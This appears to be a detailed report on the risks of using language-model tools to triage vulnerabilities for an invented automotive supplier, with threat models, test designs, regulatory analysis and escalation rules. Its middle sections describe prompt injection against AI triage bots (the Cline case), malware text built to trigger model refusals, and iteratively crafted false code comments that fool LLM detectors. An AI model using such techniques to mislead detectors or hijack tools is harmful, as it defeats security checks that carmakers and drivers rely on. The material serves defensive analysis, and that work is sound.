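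Jay Jacobs, who co-created EPSS, and his fellow developers wrote in 2023 that someone could poison inputs such as GitHub and Twitter. They added that they had no evidence of this in practice and that using many sources limits the effect of any one fake. Critics quoted by ReversingLabs, a security company, object that EPSS counts references without verifying them and that outsiders can't inspect its code or data. In the same article, Jacobs argues that defenders have to react to subtle signals, such as a new exploit on GitHub.

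EPSS has changed twice since the test. Version 4 added mentions from hundreds of websites, which gives an attacker more places to post fake mentions but makes each one count for less. According to Empirical Security, version 5 is better at recognising attack code, so an empty file may no longer work. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on either version.

Fake attack code is already common on GitHub. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck accepted only about 45% of the new GitHub exploit repositories it reviewed in 2026, down from about 51%. The most common reason for rejection was that a repository contained no exploit code, and the second most common was that its code was an AI-written fake. People often post such fakes to spread disinformation, gain attention or improve a CV. Peterson adds that many commercial products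 treat such repositories as signs of risk without checking them.

Lowering a score is harder because an attacker can add posts but can't delete other people's. Ikar did not try it. An attacker might manage it by requesting the CVE first and describing the flaw blandly, without terms like "remote attackers" and "code execution", which were among the most influential inputs in version 3. This idea is still theoretical. Attackers could also choose flaws that already have low scores, without faking anything. Jacobs and colleagues raised that possibility too but knew of no evidence for it.

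### Hostile text

A language model receives its instructions and the material it analyses as one run of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. *Skill-Inject* (2026) describes how attackers exploit this through indirect prompt injection. They put instructions into a web page, an email or a tool's output, and the model follows them when it reads that content during an ordinary task. A ranking tool regularly reads advisories, code comments and bug reports that could contain such instructions. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), Ariel Fogel of the software security organisation OWASP calls indirect prompt injection an "unresolved problem". *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for it by August.

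The real attack closest to the supplier's situation hit Cline, an AI coding tool whose developers used a language model to sort incoming bug reports. According to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), a researcher disclosed the weakness on 9 February 2026 and someone exploited it eight days later. The AI Incident Database's *Unknown Actor Reportedly Exploited Cline's Claude-Powered GitHub Issue-Triage Workflow* (2026) reports that the attacker combined prompt injection with a flaw in the project's build system to obtain publishing credentials. The attacker then released an unauthorised version of Cline that installed another AI agent on the computers of developers who updated during an eight-hour window. Cline called that agent non-malicious and found no evidence that user data had leaked. The attacker could change the product through a bot that only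 sorted reports because the bot ran in the same system that published releases.

Other attackers write text aimed at AI scanners. The security company Koi found a malicious package containing an unused line of text that says the code is legitimate, but doesn't know whether it ever fooled a scanner. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a subtler trick in a real sample of the Shai-Hulud worm. The file opened with text resembling a request about weapons, so that a model's safety filter would refuse to process it. Cohen's team at the security company JFrog tested the file on several models. Every Claude set-up blocked the analysis, and Gemini blocked it through its programming interface but not in its chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen read the whole file and identified the malware. If a ranking tool records a refusal as "nothing found",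 it will dismiss the flaw without assessing it.

The most detailed measurements come from *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026). In the study, an AI agent wrote C and C++ functions that each contained a known type of flaw, the use of a pointer that may be empty, and then added comments falsely claiming that the code was safe. In the telematics unit, such a comment might claim that another module has already checked every message. The agent tried up to ten styles of comment and used the detector's explanations to rewrite them for up to five rounds. The table shows how often the comments changed a correct verdict of "vulnerable" to "safe" on four detectors.

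| Detector | No defence | Told to distrust comments | Separate pass on code without comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul (small local model) | 97.4% | 93.9% | 49.6% |
| VulnLLM-R (small local model) | 91.2% | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| Vul-RAG (GPT-4o mini with past CVEs) | 95.5% | 42.3% | 49.5% |
| VulTrial (GPT-4o agents that debate) | 100.0% | 99.0% | 96.2% |

The most persuasive comments imitated a step-by-step security analysis. In VulTrial, the agent assigned to defend the code used the false comments as arguments. A separate filter that removed every claim the visible code couldn't confirm worked best. It let through less than 3% of the comments, but Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested it on comments written before the filter was in place. An attacker who could practise against the filter would probably do better.

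These results overstate the danger from a casual attacker. A fixed comment declaring the pointer safe worked only 3% to 17% of the time, so most of the success came from repeated tries against a copy of the detector. The models are also small or old, and they were tested on finding new flaws, not on judging a known CVE. But an attacker who can change a library's code may well be able to get a copy of the tool.

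### False data from a supplier or feed

The invented CVEs that JFrog exposed in July 2026 show that false records can enter vulnerability databases and receive high severity ratings. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, checked six of them against the code of SQLite, a widely used database library. One cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that had only 2,706 lines. Even so, both the NVD and CISA's data listed some as critical, and Red Hat gave one a severity score of 10 before lowering it to 7.6. No step in the process requires anyone to reproduce the flaw.

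Coopersmith (2026) notes in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that most organisations that issue CVEs for other people's code rely on trust. The fake CVEs affected embedded code too, since ESP32-audioI2S is an audio library for a small microcontroller. MITRE, which runs the CVE programme and had issued these records, appears to have rejected them all on 31 July, within days of publication. SQLite's lead developer complains in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026) that MITRE never contacted the project and demands far more proof to remove a CVE than to add one. That imbalance helps an attacker flood the system with fake CVEs, but it also makes genuine ones harder to withdraw. Nobody has shown that whoever wrote the fakes meant to harm anyone's ranking.

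An attacker could also take over a trusted channel. The training organisation SANS lists the case of Nx Console, a developer tool that attackers replaced with a malicious version for about 18 minutes on 19 May 2026. That attack delivered harmful software, not false vulnerability data, but an intruder at the modem maker could use the supplier's channel to send false data. Changing a library's version from 2.4 to 2.7 in the component list would make the match disappear, and a false VEX statement of "not affected" would close the case. This route is inferred from how the process works, not from a known case.

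### Theft of the tool's records

Thieves already target the people and programs that handle vulnerabilities. Datadog Security Labs' *Getting a taste of your own medicine* (2024) describes an attacker who planted malware in GitHub repositories that offered attack code for known CVEs. The campaign exposed more than 390,000 credentials. An analyst at the supplier could run such malware while testing whether attack code works, and so could a tool that runs the code automatically. The small security company getcommit.dev describes a 2026 campaign in which attackers used hidden text to instruct AI coding assistants to run a "security scan" that collected secrets from the computer and sent them out.

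An attacker could use these methods to steal a more valuable target, a car supplier's ranked list of vulnerabilities. A tool is especially exposed when it reads outside text, has access to private records and can contact the internet, because an attacker can then use the outside text to try to make it send the records out.

### Burying one flaw or flooding the queue

Hostile text can change a flaw's score much more than the fake activity in Ikar's test, which raised a score by a factor of 1.4. The chances worked out earlier from VEX-Bench were 50% for a flagged match and 1.5% for a cleared one. With those chances, changing the verdict on the message library from "affected" to "not affected" cuts its expected harm from 3 to 0.09, a factor of 33. To get the same drop through EPSS, an attacker would have to lower the probability from 2% to 0.06%.

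Flooding the tool with invented CVEs requires less skill. In the earlier example, the supplier's top 100 contained 30 of the 50 flaws that attackers would exploit. If 40 invented CVEs entered at the top, the 40 lowest real entries would drop out. If the exploited flaws were spread evenly through the list, 12 of the 30 would be lost and coverage would fall from 60% to 36%. A good ranking places more of the exploited flaws near the top, so the loss should be smaller. A flood can also bury a chosen flaw. If the message library is 80th, 21 false entries above it would push it off the list.

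Floods are more likely, since they have already happened without any evident plan, but people notice them. Experts were emailing Hipp about the fake CVEs within days. A single buried flaw attracts no such attention, and once the carmaker has received "not affected", nobody is likely to look again. For the brake controller and the telematics unit, the supplier should worry more about a buried flaw than a flood.

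### Safeguards and their limits

Some fakes are easy to catch before they take up one of the 100 places. Berger recommends checking whether the maintainers list the flaw, whether the record links to a fix, and whether the functions it cites exist in the version it names. The supplier can also require an analyst's approval before one component takes more than, for example, ten places. But a careful forger would cite real functions, and a genuine new report may not have a fix yet. Suspicious entries should therefore get a short manual check, because if the tool deleted them, an attacker could hide a real flaw by making its record look fake.

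Cohen advises marking where a file begins and ends and telling the model to treat everything inside as data. This takes little effort, but Wu and Nita-Rotaru's results show that an instruction alone often fails. More training doesn't necessarily help either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training agents on more injection attacks made them easier to hijack.

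Limits on access still hold when hostile text misleads the model. A read-only tool can't change a product or send a VEX statement, and that restriction would have stopped the worst of the Cline attack. But a read-only tool can still leak private data, because even a web search can carry it out in the query. It's safer to split the work between one process that fetches public records but can't see the supplier's code and another that reads the code but has no internet connection. The list of unfixed flaws belongs in separate storage that neither process can read in full. Hostile text can still pass from the first process to the second and distort a verdict, but an attacker can no longer easily use it to extract data.

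For serious cases, the supplier needs a second method with different weaknesses. Another language model that reads the same comments is a poor choice, since the comments misled all four detectors. A conventional code checker ignores comments, and Wu and Nita-Rotaru say such checkers can catch the flaws used in their study. But if both methods start from the same false component list, both will miss the flaw.

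Running a model locally keeps source code and component lists inside the company, which some contracts may require. It doesn't make the model harder to fool, as the two small local models in the table show, and anyone can download the same model and practise attacks on it. A hosted model may be more capable, but the supplier has to trust the provider with its code, and the provider's safety filters can block an analysis. If either kind of model refuses to analyse a case, the case should go to another method or a person.

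The invented supplier's threat model could look like this:

| Asset | Route | Effect | Safeguard | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the ranking | Fake posts and attack code | Real flaws lose places | Check attack code; investigate sudden jumps | Convincing fakes; the supplier doesn't control EPSS's inputs |
| Analysts' 100 places | Invented CVEs | Wasted studies and more misses | Quick check of the cited code; limit per component | Fakes that cite real functions |
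| Verdict on a single flaw | Hostile text in code or an advisory | The carmaker receives a false "not affected" | Comment filter; second method for parts that can injure | Text that an attacker has adapted to the filter |
| Component lists | Intruder at a part maker | No match appears | Signed lists; comparison with the compiled software | A false list with a valid signature |
| List of unfixed flaws | Break-in, or a hijacked tool | A guide to attacking cars on the road | Separate storage; no internet access for the tool that reads it | Staff with legitimate access |
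| Source code | Hosted model, or hostile text | Outsiders can search it for new flaws | Local model, or strict terms with the provider | A breach at the supplier or the provider |

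## Which decisions the tool may make, and what it must prove first

A supplier that adopts a ranking tool has to decide whether the tool may gather evidence, move a case up or down the list, or close it without human approval. A tool can be good enough for some of these actions and not for others, so the supplier should approve each one separately. The vehicle industry has rules for engineering tools, but the best model for testing a ranking tool comes from general IT, and no automotive supplier appears to have published a test of its own.

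### Four separate powers

Mistakes in gathering evidence usually do little harm. If the tool names a function that doesn't exist, the analyst finds out on opening the file. If it moves a harmless case up, an analyst wastes time studying it but discovers the mistake. Wrongly moving a case down is more serious because the mistake itself keeps people from looking. Wrongly closing a case is worse, because it leaves the list and the carmaker may already have a "not affected" statement, while a case near the bottom can still rise again when someone publishes attack code. The tool therefore needs much stronger proof before it may move cases down or close them.

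Moving cases up also carries a risk, because each harmless case the tool promotes into the top 100 pushes another out. The invented supplier could limit the tool to 20 of the 100 places and fill the other 80 by a simple rule.

In *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026) sort uses of a language model into risk classes by how independently the model acts, on four levels from "assisted" to "fully automated", and by how much harm a wrong output could do. Closing a case in the telematics unit without review would be fully automated and high in impact, which puts it in their top risk class. For that class, they want extensive validation, a fallback, and a person who can always step in.

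Moving a case down the list is harder to classify. For most cases the tool acts alone, because an analyst who reads only the top 100 isn't supervising rank 1,500. Still, the arrangement resembles the framework's "supervised" level, since the analyst can open the list at any time. The framework is a proposal from a research centre in Karlsruhe with close ties to vehicle engineering. It doesn't supply error rates, so the supplier still has to set its own pass marks.

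### A scope statement for the invented supplier

A test result applies only to the set-up that the supplier tested, so the supplier should write down the set-up first.

| Item | What the supplier settles |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To order the analysts' work on publicly reported vulnerabilities |
| Products | The telematics and infotainment units, in software builds listed by number |
| Data sources | CVE records, the NVD, Open Source Vulnerabilities, KEV, EPSS, maintainers' advisories, source code, and one SBOM per build |
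| Maximum data age | One day for public data; the SBOM must match the build exactly |
| Version | One fixed version of the language model, its prompt and its search tools, with EPSS version 5 |
| Permitted now | Gathering evidence; moving cases up, into at most 20 places |
| Permitted after a test | Moving infotainment cases down; later, closing minor ones |
| Never permitted | Sending a VEX statement or changing its own scope |

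The one-day limit is a judgement. More than half of the KEV listings in Martinuz and Ceravolo's data came within a week of publication, so a weekly download could use up most of the available warning time. If the data is too old or the model version changes, the tool can no longer move cases down until the supplier has updated the data or repeated the test.

The tool may collect evidence on some cases but not rank them, and a person decides their priority. The brake controller is the clearest example because a missed vulnerability there could kill someone, a low EPSS score means almost nothing for such a part, and the VEX-Bench test of language models contained no C or C++ code.

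The supplier should also exclude flaws in chip hardware. CVSS gives them lower scores because the attacker needs physical access, and the tool's sources don't show how many units share a key. The supplier should exclude vulnerabilities without a CVE as well, because they have no EPSS score and often no public repair for the tool to trace. They may also be direct warnings from a part maker, which are too important to leave to a model with no track record on such cases. The supplier should also exclude the modem because it doesn't have the modem's source code.

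The tool also may not lower the ranking of any vulnerability in KEV, because someone has already exploited it. At KEV's share of all CVEs in December 2022, this rule would cover only about 10 of the 2,000 matches. Cases with missing data, or that the model refuses to analyse, must also go to a person. There could be many of these, so before signing the statement the supplier should count how many of last quarter's matches this second rule would have excluded.

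### When closing a case without review pays

Suppose that a review costs 400 euros of an analyst's time, and that a miss costs the supplier 2 million euros on average in late repairs, update campaigns and claims from carmakers. Let p be the probability that a case matters. Closing the case unread saves 400 euros but has an expected cost of p × 2,000,000 euros. Closing is the cheaper choice only if

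p × 2,000,000 < 400, which means p < 400 / 2,000,000 = 1 / 5,000

The limit on p is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss. Current tools are probably well above it. The earlier estimate from VEX-Bench gives a match that GPT-5.5 clears a 1.5% chance of being affected. If one in ten affected matches matters, p is 0.15%, and closing the case without a review has an expected cost of 3,000 euros, more than seven times the cost of the review.

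To show that a tool is below the limit, analysts would have to review cases that it cleared and count the misses. Suppose they find none in n cases. If the true miss rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, the supplier can rule out every p for which that chance is under 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

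p ≈ 3 / n

Three hundred cleared cases without a miss show that the miss rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 5,000, the supplier needs about 15,000 independent cleared cases without a miss, or about 23,700 with one miss.

At 100 studies a quarter, 15,000 cases would take more than 37 years, by which time the model, the products and the attackers would all have changed. The reviews would cost 6 million euros, as much as three misses. Cheaper reviews wouldn't help, because they lower the limit and the supplier then needs more of them, so the total stays at about three times the cost of a miss. For flaws this expensive, a supplier can't realistically prove by counting that a tool may close cases alone.

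The tool may make decisions where a miss costs little. For example, a miss might cost 20,000 euros if the worst result is that the music player crashes until the next routine update. The tool must first prove that it misses no more than 1 case in 50, which takes 150 cases without a miss and costs 60,000 euros. A tool with a true miss rate of 0.15% would pass this test about four times in five.

The model leaves out several things, most of which are reasons for more caution. It assumes that cases are independent, but many of the 2,000 matches come from the same libraries, and a tool that misreads one library may be wrong about all of its flaws. If cases are right or wrong together in groups of ten, 15,000 cases provide only as much evidence as 1,500 independent ones, and the bound is 1 in 500. The bound also applies only to cases like those in the test, so it doesn't cover a case that an attacker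 has written to fool the tool.

An average can also conceal one very large loss. Ninety-nine misses at 100,000 euros each and one at 190 million average about 2 million. A company that the largest loss would bankrupt needs a stricter limit, and a sum in euros is a poor measure of how serious a brake failure is. Analysts' mistakes, however, allow a looser limit. If a review recognises only 80% of the flaws that matter, it is worth less, and the limit rises to 1 in 4,000.

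The formula's most important omission is review capacity. It compares closing a case with reviewing it, but this supplier can review only 100 of its 2,000 matches. For the other 1,900, the alternative to closing is to leave the case open at a low rank, which costs almost nothing and lets it rise again later. Closing a case therefore gains the supplier little unless a carmaker is waiting for a VEX statement. Taken at face value, the numbers support hiring analysts, because reviewing all 2,000 matches would cost 800,000 euros a quarter, less than half the cost of one miss.

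### An acceptance test

The supplier can test the tool in a trial that records its output but doesn't use it. The tool ranks new matches as they arrive, and the analysts work without seeing its rankings. Replaying last year's cases would be faster, but the inputs can then include information that only became available later. The trial has to use the supplier's own products, with the versions and limits in the scope statement.

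The tool should have to beat simple rules. Oka and Vadamalu discuss CVSS, EPSS and SSVC as options for carmakers, and each can produce a list from the same matches to compare with the tool's. The comparison can follow Martinuz and Ceravolo, who ranked cases without a score last instead of counting them as zero. They also varied the number of places. With places for 1% of the 2025 CVEs instead of 5%, EPSS caught 8 CVEs that were later added to KEV, and CVSS could have caught from 3 to 9, depending on how ties were broken. The supplier should therefore also check whether the tool still beats the simple rules with 50 or 200 places.

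Later attacks are too rare to test the tool against. At the 2025 rate in Martinuz and Ceravolo's data, about two of every 2,000 matches would enter KEV in the following six months. A tool that cleared every case without examining it would have a better than even chance of missing no such match in 600 random cases. The supplier needs to test the tool against its analysts' verdicts instead. The analysts should study every case that either the tool or the best simple rule puts in its top 100, without knowing which list it came from, and a random sample of the cases that the tool cleared.

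One quarter's results are unlikely to be enough to show that the tool is better than the simple rule. Suppose the tool's top 100 contains 12 flaws that matter and the rule's contains 8, with 6 on both lists. The tool alone found 6, and the rule alone found 2. If the two methods were equally good, the tool would still lead by at least this much by chance about one time in seven. If the same result occurred in each of three quarters, for a total of 18 to 6, the probability would fall to about one in 90.

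The overall figure can hide a failure in one product. Suppose the infotainment unit has 36 affected matches and the telematics unit has 4, and the tool finds 35 and 1 of them. It has found 90% of the total but missed three of the four in the unit that places emergency calls. The supplier should report results by product and by type of flaw, although the groups soon become small. Splitting 300 reviewed cases evenly among twelve types leaves 25 in each, and finding no misses in 25 cases shows only that the miss rate is below about 11%.

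These pass marks would suit the example:

| Power | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Analysts check 100 reports | At least 95 cite real files, versions and functions |
| Moving up | Three quarters against the best simple rule | More flaws that matter in the same number of places, by a margin that chance would rarely produce |
| Moving infotainment cases down | Analysts review 300 cases that the tool cleared | No miss |
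| Closing minor infotainment cases | Analysts review 150 such cases that the tool cleared | No miss |

The sample for moving flaws down the ranking is larger because such moves would apply to serious infotainment flaws as well as minor ones. The 300 reviews would cost 120,000 euros and take three quarters of the analysts' total capacity, so the supplier would have to pay for outside help.

Published studies can't replace this work. Ullah and colleagues gave only 6 of the 23 studies they assessed full marks for reporting results clearly and reproducibly. They recommend that the field next run a test much like this trial, in which researchers separate cases by time, report costs and have analysts check the results.

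### Tool management under ISO/SAE 21434

The vehicle standard already requires some of this evidence. One of its objectives, in ISO's wording, is to "provide evidence that the use of tools does not adversely affect cybersecurity". According to Model Engineering Solutions' *Tool Management for Compliance*, the requirement covers development, production and maintenance tools. A ranking tool fits best under maintenance. It doesn't change the product's code, but a wrong verdict can leave a flaw unfixed in cars on the road.

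The standard doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Validas' *EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA)* points out that the standard defines no security levels, classes or qualification goals for tools, and calls this the "Tool Security Gap". Validas sells help with such problems, but its description matches the standard's broad wording. The supplier has to choose a method and defend it to its customers. The scope statement and the trial's records would be a good start.

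### Borrowing the tool-confidence method from ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in vehicles, has a more precise method. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials* explains how two ratings set a tool confidence level. Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunctioning tool can't introduce an error into the product or miss one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if the company is highly confident that it would prevent or catch a wrong output, TD2 if it is moderately confident, and TD3 in all other cases. TI1 always gives level 1, which requires no qualification. With TI2, the level matches the detection rating, and level 3 requires the most qualification.

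A ranking tool can fail to detect a flaw, so it is TI2. The detection rating depends on the power:

| Power | Who would notice a mistake | Detection | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | The analyst who checks the cited code | TD1 or TD2 | 1 or 2 |
| Moving up | The analyst who studies the case, but nobody for the case it displaces | TD2 | 2 |
| Moving down | Only someone who reads low-ranked cases | TD3 | 3 |
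| Closing | Probably nobody | TD3 | 3 |

These ratings are one reasonable application of the method, which was designed for safety engineering tools such as compilers. This part of the method carries over well because it rates each use of a tool separately. It also gives the supplier a way to lower the level. If analysts regularly read a sample of low-ranked cases, moving a case down might be rated TD2.

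The qualification step is harder to apply to a language model. ISO 26262 accepts four kinds of evidence: experience from earlier use, an assessment of how the vendor developed the tool, validation by testing, and development to a safety standard. A supplier that rents a language model can't inspect how it was developed and won't find that the vendor followed a safety standard. Experience with one version is weak evidence about the next. That leaves testing. Because a language model can give different answers to the same case, the supplier should run each test case several times and count the worst answer. It should also treat each new model version as a new tool and test it again before letting it move any vulnerability down the ranking.

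Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that qualifying a tool shows whether it works correctly on its own, but not how it affects the engineer using it. An engineer who starts from an AI's analysis may look only where the AI has looked. Siddique estimates that such engineers spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking what the AI found, which leaves less for finding what it missed. If so, even the TD1 rating for gathering evidence is too optimistic. Siddique would qualify the whole workflow instead of the tool, and favours having people do their own analysis before they see the AI's.

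The paper is theoretical, and its percentages are not measurements. It also deals with hazard analysis, where experts can legitimately disagree. Testing is more useful here than Siddique allows, because analysts can check whether the telematics unit calls the message parser. The paper's advice about workflow is still sound. If analysts will see the tool's verdict in daily use, the supplier should also run part of the trial that way and compare their error rate with that of analysts who don't see the verdict.

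### Whether the EU AI Act treats the tool as high-risk

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs a third-party conformity assessment under the EU product laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or because its use is listed in Annex III.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or automation unrelated to safety don't qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

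The ranking tool arguably counts as a safety component. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May before the amendment, accept that a cybersecurity component can be a safety component. They count false negatives and drift as malfunctions, and they say endangerment includes leaving a product in an unsafe state. The tool could leave a vehicle in that state by missing a vulnerability in the telematics unit. Running the tool as a remote service would not change its classification.

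The case against seems stronger. The definition covers a component of a product, which the European Commission explains as a system that is, or is meant to be, part of the product. The ranking tool stays in the supplier's office. The draft's vehicle example is a lane assistant that could steer into a collision, whereas a miss by the ranking tool harms someone only if no analyst catches it and an attacker then uses the flaw.

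Even if a court disagreed, the direct effect would be small. The Act lists vehicle approval laws in Section B of Annex I. For high-risk systems in products covered by Section B, only the classification rule and a few other articles apply, not the main duties. The European Union expects to add corresponding requirements to vehicle law "in due course", so the supplier should watch for changes there.

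The telematics unit is also radio equipment, which belongs to Section A, where the main duties do apply. But radio law lets manufacturers assess the safety of such equipment themselves. Under the July amendment, outside assessments required only because of other risks, such as radio interference, don't count either. This route therefore looks closed too.

Annex III fits even less well. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* notes that it includes safety components used to manage road traffic, but a tool that ranks flaws in car parts doesn't manage traffic. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* adds that systems used solely for cybersecurity are outside that category.

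The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products and safety components. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and a new language model might count as such a change. Whatever the system's risk class, a company that uses AI must take measures to support its staff's understanding of it.

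The tool is therefore probably not high-risk, but the guidelines are a draft, and the European Commission states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The supplier should keep its reasoning for this classification on file with the scope statement, because the tool's stated purpose affects its class. If the supplier promised in its sales material that the tool protects drivers' lives, it would be harder to argue that the tool only sets the order of the analysts' work.

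## When a person must decide, and how quickly

The scope statement leaves some cases to people, but unless it also names those people, the cases may wait until it is too late to act. Escalation means passing a case from the tool to a named person who has the authority to decide it. The deadlines for escalation come partly from EU law and partly from contracts with carmakers. The evidence on how well people check automated advice comes from general IT, medicine and military training, because nobody appears to have published an experiment with analysts at a vehicle supplier.

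### An escalation procedure

The invented supplier could use this procedure:

| Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Authority | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of exploitation, such as a KEV entry or a carmaker's report | Security lead on call | Respond in 1 hour and decide in 4, day or night | Start containment and send legal notices | Time and source of the first signal; everyone notified |
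| Possible physical harm: any brake-controller case, or a flaw that could block the emergency call | Safety engineer, with an analyst | 1 working day | Set the priority; order a full study | Worst outcome considered |
| Missing or old data, or a refusal by the model | Analyst | 5 working days | Find the data, or order a study | What was missing and what replaced it |
| Disagreement between methods | Analyst who has seen neither result | 3 working days | Choose a result, or order a study | Both results and the reason for the choice |
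| A case unlike the test cases | Analyst for that product | 3 working days | Decide without the tool | What was unfamiliar |
| A proposal to close a safety-related case | Analyst and safety engineer, separately | Before any VEX statement goes out | Close only if both agree | Both judgements and the evidence |

These time limits are judgements, except the one-day limit for acting on exploitation, which comes from the law. If a case meets several triggers, the shortest limit applies. If the person responsible does not decide in time, the case goes to their manager and stays open. Each role also needs a deputy, because flaws can become public during holidays.

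The physical-harm trigger depends on the product, so it applies even if the tool rates the flaw as trivial. This matters because the language models that Al Haddad and colleagues tested were weakest on the SSVC question about harm to people and essential functions.

If disagreement between ranking methods triggers escalation, it needs a narrow definition. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026) compared three ways of choosing which of 74,909 security alerts to escalate, and the three mostly prioritised different groups of alerts. If any difference in ranking counted as disagreement, the supplier would have to escalate much of its list. It could instead count only cases where one method's result is "affected" and another's is "not affected".

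### How a tool can hand over uncertain cases

The simplest method is a confidence threshold. The tool estimates the probability that a match affects the product and decides only when that estimate is very high or very low. For example, it might flag everything above 80%, clear everything below 2% and send the rest to an analyst, including the message library if its estimate were 30%. The thresholds work as intended only if the probabilities are well calibrated.

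If a language model does not give a usable probability, the supplier can run it several times on the same case and escalate if the verdicts differ. But a model can be consistently wrong. In the VEX-Bench test by Shi and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found 9 of the 22 affected cases in each of its three runs. If these were the same 9 cases, comparing the runs would have revealed none of the 13 misses.

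To reject unfamiliar inputs, the supplier compares each new case with those in its acceptance test, for instance by programming language, weakness type and component, and the tool hands a person any case that is too different. If the test contained only Java and Go code, a flaw in C++ code would go to a person however confident the tool was.

In learning to defer, developers train a model to predict whether the tool or a person will handle a case better. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, describe systems that advise only when they are likely to improve on the person's own judgement, including some that adapt to an individual's strengths. For the supplier, handing over a case pays if

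tool's miss rate × cost of a miss > analyst's miss rate × cost of a miss + cost of a review

Suppose a miss costs 100,000 euros and a review costs 400. For one type of flaw, the tool misses 2 in 100 cases and an analyst misses 0.5 in 100. The expected cost per case is 2,000 euros with the tool and 900 with the analyst (500 for misses plus 400 for the review), so the case should go to the analyst. If the tool missed only 0.6 in 100, its expected cost would be 600 euros and the case should stay with the tool. To estimate these rates, the supplier needs many cases that both the tool and an analyst have judged, but at 100 studies a quarter it has few.

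### Why a confident error gets through

Suppose the component list for the telematics unit wrongly shows the repaired version of the message library. The tool clears the case with 99% confidence. The case resembles hundreds in the acceptance test, so the check for unfamiliar inputs accepts it. The deferral model was trained on similar cases that the tool got right, so it leaves the decision to the tool. None of these methods escalates the case, because they all rely on the same false version number.

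The model can also make mistakes when its input data is accurate. Ullah and colleagues warn that language models can give a confident, plausible rationale that has no basis in the advisory or code provided. They consider this risk highest when someone asks for a score without supplying evidence for it.

The supplier therefore needs checks that don't depend on the tool's confidence, such as the physical-harm trigger and audits of cleared cases. A stricter option is to let the tool dismiss a warning only if a conventional program can prove that the error is impossible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) does this for warnings from code checkers. A language model collects the relevant code and builds a small test program around it, and the warning stays unless Frama-C, an established analyser, can then rule out the error.

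Filters that relied on GPT-5.5's own judgement were 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate overall because they removed more false alarms. But they missed 27.5% to 45.0% of the confirmed bugs. The stricter method also found a real vulnerability that a language model and a manual review had both missed. Frama-C analyses C code, so the approach is promising for ECU software. However, the study covers warnings about possible code errors, not CVE matches, and a proof does not help if the component list is wrong.

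### Whether people catch the tool's mistakes

People who work with automated advice tend to rely on it too much and to discount evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias. Security practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked overreliance on language models as a greater concern than invented facts, though many were willing to adopt the models anyway because of competitive pressure.

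None of the 23 studies that Ullah and colleagues reviewed measured how a tool changes analysts' triage decisions. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured this for phishing emails, which the review did not cover. Bono tested a Microsoft product on 167 professional security analysts, who each sorted 25 emails reported by real users into malicious and harmless. A control group of 52 worked without the AI agent, 56 saw its verdicts and reasons, and 59 received the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an agent was involved.

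The agent had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono created mistakes by swapping some of its verdicts and explanations. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious.

| Type of email | Analysts who saw the verdicts: wrong answers | Control group: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, but the agent called it harmless | 46% | 17% |
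| Harmless, but the agent called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, and the agent was right | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, and the agent was right | 14% | 35% |

Only the differences in the first and last rows are statistically significant. Analysts who saw a false "harmless" verdict were nearly three times as likely to miss the attack. They had been told that 95% of such verdicts were correct, so trusting them was not careless. The control group also raised many more false alarms (last row), so much of the effect may come from the "harmless" label making people less willing to call an email malicious, whether or not it was.

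Bono concludes that analysts should not spend time on emails the agent considers harmless. With the agent filtering the queue, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, although Microsoft sells the agent and so has an interest in the result. For office email, it is reasonable to accept some missed emails in exchange for that speed. In a telematics unit, a missed vulnerability can stay in vehicles on the road for years, so the result is a better argument for hiding the agent's verdict until the analyst has looked than for skipping whatever the agent considers harmless.

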